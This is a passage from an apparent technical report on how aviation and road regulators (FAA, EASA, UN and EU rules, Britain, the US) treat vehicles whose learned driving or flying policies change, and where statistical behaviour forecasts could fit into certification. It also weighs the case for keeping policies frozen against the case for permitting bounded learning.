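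The forecast can also include an explicit allowance for events the model leaves out. Suppose reviewers have sorted 500 incidents into types, and ten types have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, gives a chance of about 10/500, or 2%, that the next incident will be of a new type. If forecasters expect 100 incidents next quarter, they should allow for about two incidents of new types.

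Forecasters can test this allowance like any other forecast. If seven incidents of new types occurred instead of the expected two, the allowance would almost certainly be too small, since the chance of seven or more would be only about 0.5% if it were right. They can also back-test it by taking the list of known types from a year ago and counting the later incidents that didn't fit any of them.

The formula assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, but a policy update can change that mix. The developer should therefore use a larger allowance after each update until reviewers have examined enough new incidents. The count also doesn't measure severity. An unexpected incident could be a car blocking a driveway or a car entering a flooded road, so a forecast of harm needs a separate, cautious assumption about how bad the unknown events could be.

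## What aviation and road regulators accept

Aviation and road regulators mostly approve specific versions of software, and none of the regimes described here appears to offer a way to approve a vehicle whose driving or flying policy keeps changing in operation. Several do require monitoring after approval, and a behaviour forecast would fit most easily into that monitoring.

### The American roadmap

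The FAA expects its existing equipment rules to be adequate for learned systems. These rules set the required result (the equipment performs its intended function, and its failures have acceptable effects) and leave the method to the developer. The supporting standards are harder to apply. They call for engineers to trace software back to its requirements, but engineers can't do this with a neural network, because training sets the weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

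A developer may retrain a learned system on data from service, as long as each new version goes through safety assurance. That approach can't work for a system that keeps learning in service, so the FAA wants the assurance strategy to "address the learning itself". Its 2024 roadmap suggests building assurance into either the operating environment or the learning process. A runtime monitor is an example of the first, and clipping each update to a certified region, as in *SafeAdapt*, is an example of the second. The roadmap also says that learning systems may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or "recurrent certification", but it does not describe what an applicant would have to submit.

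Certifying systems that keep learning in operation is not a priority for the FAA. In its July 2024 roadmap, the agency thought that regulators might agree within three to five years on methods for highly critical systems that stop learning before they enter service, but it expected work on systems that keep learning to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. The FAA calls the roadmap a living document, but no later edition seems to have appeared, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, still cites the 2024 version. Certification is unsolved even for systems that do not learn in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

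The roadmap advises developers to start where failures matter least, and describes small drones as ideal for gaining early experience. It also plans research on runtime monitors, and raises the question of why a backup controller that can guarantee safety isn't flying the aircraft all the time. Usually the reason is that the backup does less. A controller that lands a drone on the nearest clear ground may be very safe, but it can't deliver a parcel. The developer then has to show how often the backup will be needed, which a behaviour forecast could estimate.

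### The European texts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the most explicit about learning in operation. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. It also excludes reinforcement learning, even when training finishes before approval.

The paper sorts applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 machines have full authority, with remote supervision or none, and Issue 02 does not cover them. A pilotless aircraft that made its own decisions and kept learning would therefore be outside its scope because of both its authority and its learning.

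Issue 02 also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation standards give each component a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept nothing above level C for supervised learning (training on examples with known correct answers) or above level D for unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data). Engineers can normally give a component a lower level if an independent component backs it up, but for now EASA does not allow this for learned components.

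These caps make it practical to gather statistical evidence. Level C generally corresponds to "major" failures, for which the airliner ceiling is about one per 100,000 flight hours. By the $3/p$ rule, a developer would need 300,000 failure-free hours to support that figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, could complete those hours in 11 months. EASA doesn't ask for such a demonstration, because the assurance level determines how rigorous the development process must be. But a developer could still check a forecast for a level C function against experience, as long as the policy stayed comparable for most of a year.

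On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. EASA based this rulemaking task on Issue 02, which was written for frozen models, and EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention learning in operation.

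The AI Act does address systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Article 15, which is in the part of the Act that the proposal responds to, requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This is a version of the feedback from behaviour to data described earlier, one of the main obstacles to forecasting a learning vehicle. EU law sets no method for measuring the effect.

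EASA (2026) then released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no human present. Neither addition means that EASA would accept learning in operation, because a developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before submitting it for approval, and a fully autonomous aircraft can fly on a frozen policy. EASA did not say in its announcement that the draft lifts the restriction to frozen models.

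Two ideas in the draft could still help forecasters. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an unsigned 2026 blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that developers could gather evidence from "shadow operations" and that a system which makes flying safer overall could, within limits, qualify for a lower assurance level. In shadow operation, a system typically computes what it would do while something else controls the aircraft. This would be an easy way to check many forecasts, but it would miss how the system's behaviour changes the data it later receives, because its choices would not affect where the aircraft went.

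EASA (2026) advises other aviation authorities to ask how the applicant will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in systems already in service. A forecast gives this monitoring a baseline. EASA also expects configuration control, meaning a record of exactly which version is in use, which is much harder to maintain if every aircraft develops its own version.

### The unfinished industry standard

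Regulators often accept compliance with an industry standard as a way of meeting their rules. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the ban on online learning as one of the standard's safeguards.

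The same presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That leaves no category for a policy with a 98% chance of still being acceptable next month. Probabilities can still matter before approval, since approval under the standard depends on whether the model's performance meets set thresholds and how much error is acceptable. A forecaster could help set those thresholds for a fixed model, for example by estimating how its error rate will change between summer and winter.

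The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The Air Current notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware can always give the same output for the same input, which helps to explain why certification work began with frozen models.

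### European and UN road rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, requires a wider range of evidence than the fixed set of tests that cars have traditionally needed to pass before sale in Europe. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety analysis, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle on tracks and roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

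The regulation also gives an indicative criterion for putting an automated vehicle on the market of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify other measures. A forecast could address this number directly. At an average of 30 miles an hour, it is about a third of the 2025 US road death rate. To support it from driving records alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. At the same speed that is about 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by mid-2026. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so the evidence has to come partly from analysis and simulation, with in-service reports as a later check.

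The EU regulation relies on UN Regulation 156 for software updates. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates and must check whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Software relevant to the approval carries an identification number, so an inspector can check what a car is running.

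This arrangement suits software that is updated in releases. If a car changed its own driving policy overnight, it would behave differently under the same identification number, and nobody would have decided whether the change affected its approval. For a proposed release, a forecast of how much collision or hard-braking rates might change could inform that decision but not replace it.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires the car to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The standard covers behaviour in a given situation, so an assessor can apply it to each release without estimating how often the situation occurs, although the overall risk still depends on that frequency.

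### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on future results. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. A company takes responsibility for each authorised vehicle and must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, including after software changes. The government must monitor how the vehicles perform and publish annual reports, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

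The Act does not prescribe a statistical method or set a limit on change. A company could use a forecast to argue that its next releases will stay above the human standard, and officials could compare the forecast with the monitoring data a year later. The officials would also need a forecast of human driving, since the comparison is with roads without the vehicles.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and companies can install new driving software without federal approval. The federal regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can restrict where the cars drive. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A company may rely on a forecast when deciding whether to release software, as Waymo does for one of its twelve release criteria, and regulators may never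 see the forecast.

American researchers have proposed testing basic driving skills, or *behavioural competencies*, somewhat as a driving examiner does. In the 2026 tests of Autoware described earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 14 of them. A regulator could require such tests for each release, which would catch an update that damaged a known skill. But even if a system passed all three runs of each of 99 cases for a skill, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1% per encounter. The true limit would be higher, because repeated runs of one case tend to end the same way. A learning system would also need retesting after every update, and no federal rule currently requires these tests.

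### Where a forecast could enter

None of these regimes accepts a stochastic forecast as sufficient evidence of safety. The United States does not require federal approval for road vehicles, so manufacturers do not have to prove to a federal regulator in advance that a vehicle is safe. The table lists the most plausible use of a forecast in each regime.

| Regime | How it treats a changed policy | Most plausible use of a forecast |
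|---|---|---|
| FAA | New assurance for each version; learning in operation is a research topic | Setting the interval for recurrent certification |
| EASA | Approval covers a frozen model | Deciding when monitoring data should prompt a review |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Excludes adaptive models | Setting performance thresholds before approval |
| EU road rules | Updates go through UN Regulation 156 | Supporting the safety analysis, then checking it against service |
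| UN road rules | The authority reviews updates that affect approval | Judging how much a release could change behaviour |
| Britain | The company must keep meeting the self-driving test | Supporting the claim that future releases will stay safe enough |
| United States | No federal approval of updates; recalls for defects | Supporting the company's own safety case |

Recurrent certification is the use closest to what the FAA has suggested, and the time-gap car from the section on learning as a random process shows how it might work. Once settled, the car was expected to enter its unsafe range 0.36 times per 1,000 updates. A regulator who wanted at most a 5% chance of this between inspections could require an inspection about every 140 updates. Inspections would reduce the risk only if they led to action, such as resetting the gap or suspending approval when the data no longer fitted the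 model.

A much simpler solution for that car is to write software that never lets the gap fall below 1.4 s. An assessor can verify a fixed limit more easily than a forecast and should prefer a limit wherever one is possible. Forecasts are more useful for outcomes that nobody can limit directly, such as collisions per million miles.

A regulator could also approve a range of future changes in advance. The developer would declare which parameters may change, by how much and over how many updates, and provide evidence for the whole range. The AI Act already allows something similar for many other high-risk products that continue to learn. If the provider determined and documented a change at the initial assessment, it does not count as a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment. This provision does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, whose own regulators decide how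 to implement the Act, but it shows that European lawmakers think approval and continued learning can be compatible.

The third possibility is to use a forecast as one part of a safety case. The FAA and NASA have been exploring a form of argument called Overarching Properties, in which a developer has to show that the specified behaviour is the right one (intent), that the system does what the specification requires (correctness), and that anything else it does is acceptably harmless (innocuity). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach, at the most demanding assurance level, to software that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

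A calibrated forecast could support a premise about correctness, for example that landing errors will stay within a stated range for three months. It would support innocuity much less, because it covers only the behaviours someone chose to measure. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An innocuity argument has to rule out behaviour like the school-bus violations.

### The case for keeping policies frozen

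Freezing a policy keeps the evidence about it relevant, because every test, simulation and mile driven applies to a version that still exists. Engineers can pool the results from all the vehicles that run that version. If a release has a problem, the developer can reinstall the previous one. A vehicle that keeps learning can store old copies of its parameters, but it may be unclear which copy was the last good one.

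Freezing a policy also makes accidents easier to investigate, because investigators can rerun it on the recorded sensor data and see what it does. With a system that keeps learning, they would need the parameters from the moment of the accident. To explain how the vehicle acquired those parameters, they would also need the data and every update that produced them.

The FAA distinguishes learned from learning systems by whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control, and insists that people, never the AI, are accountable for safety. A developer can reasonably answer for a version its engineers have examined, but it is harder to say what the developer should have known about a policy that one aircraft learned during one winter on one route. The law could still hold the developer liable after an accident, but that would not give an assessor any evidence beforehand.

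These arguments are strong for deep networks that control a whole vehicle, but they give weaker support to the claim that frozen policies are safe. A frozen policy becomes riskier when it meets harder conditions more often. Releases can also introduce faults, as the 2025 school-bus violations showed, and those faults reach the whole fleet.

### The case for permitting bounded learning

Some changes happen too fast for a developer to respond with a new software release. An aircraft with a damaged tail, for example, needs a different controller within seconds. The adaptive networks on NASA's F-15 helped most when the conventional controller was close to its limits. A developer could train a frozen controller on many kinds of damage in advance, but it might still perform badly with a kind that nobody anticipated. The F-15 also supports the case against learning in flight, because its networks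 kept adapting in a way that reduced stability. They needed limits on what they could learn as well as on what they could command.

Supporters of bounded learning can accept most of the case for freezing and ask for an exception under four conditions: only a few parameters may change, each stays within fixed limits, a separately verified monitor can take over, and the vehicle records every update. A drone that adjusts its control gains to the weight of its parcel could meet these conditions, and its developer could test it at the extremes of the permitted range. An assessor would still have to consider combinations of parameters and how quickly they change. For a driving network with millions of changing weights, nobody has shown how to set limits that are both verifiable and wide enough to be useful.

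For slower changes, the dispute is largely about whether learning prevents more harm than it causes. In an invented example, a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and twice a year a new road condition causes 0.1 extra crashes per million miles until the policy adapts. A reviewed release takes eight weeks to fix this, while learning in operation takes one week and so prevents 2.8 more crashes each time, or 5.6 a year.

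But suppose the cars share weekly updates, and a harmful one adds one crash per million miles for three weeks before engineers notice. Each harmful update then causes 12 extra crashes. The benefit of learning disappears once the extra risk of a harmful update, compared with releases, exceeds about 0.9% per weekly update. The developer would need about 330 consecutive updates without a harmful one, or more than six years, to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that even the total risk was below that level. Simulated learning histories could provide the evidence sooner, but only if the simulator can produce the kinds of harmful update that would occur in service.
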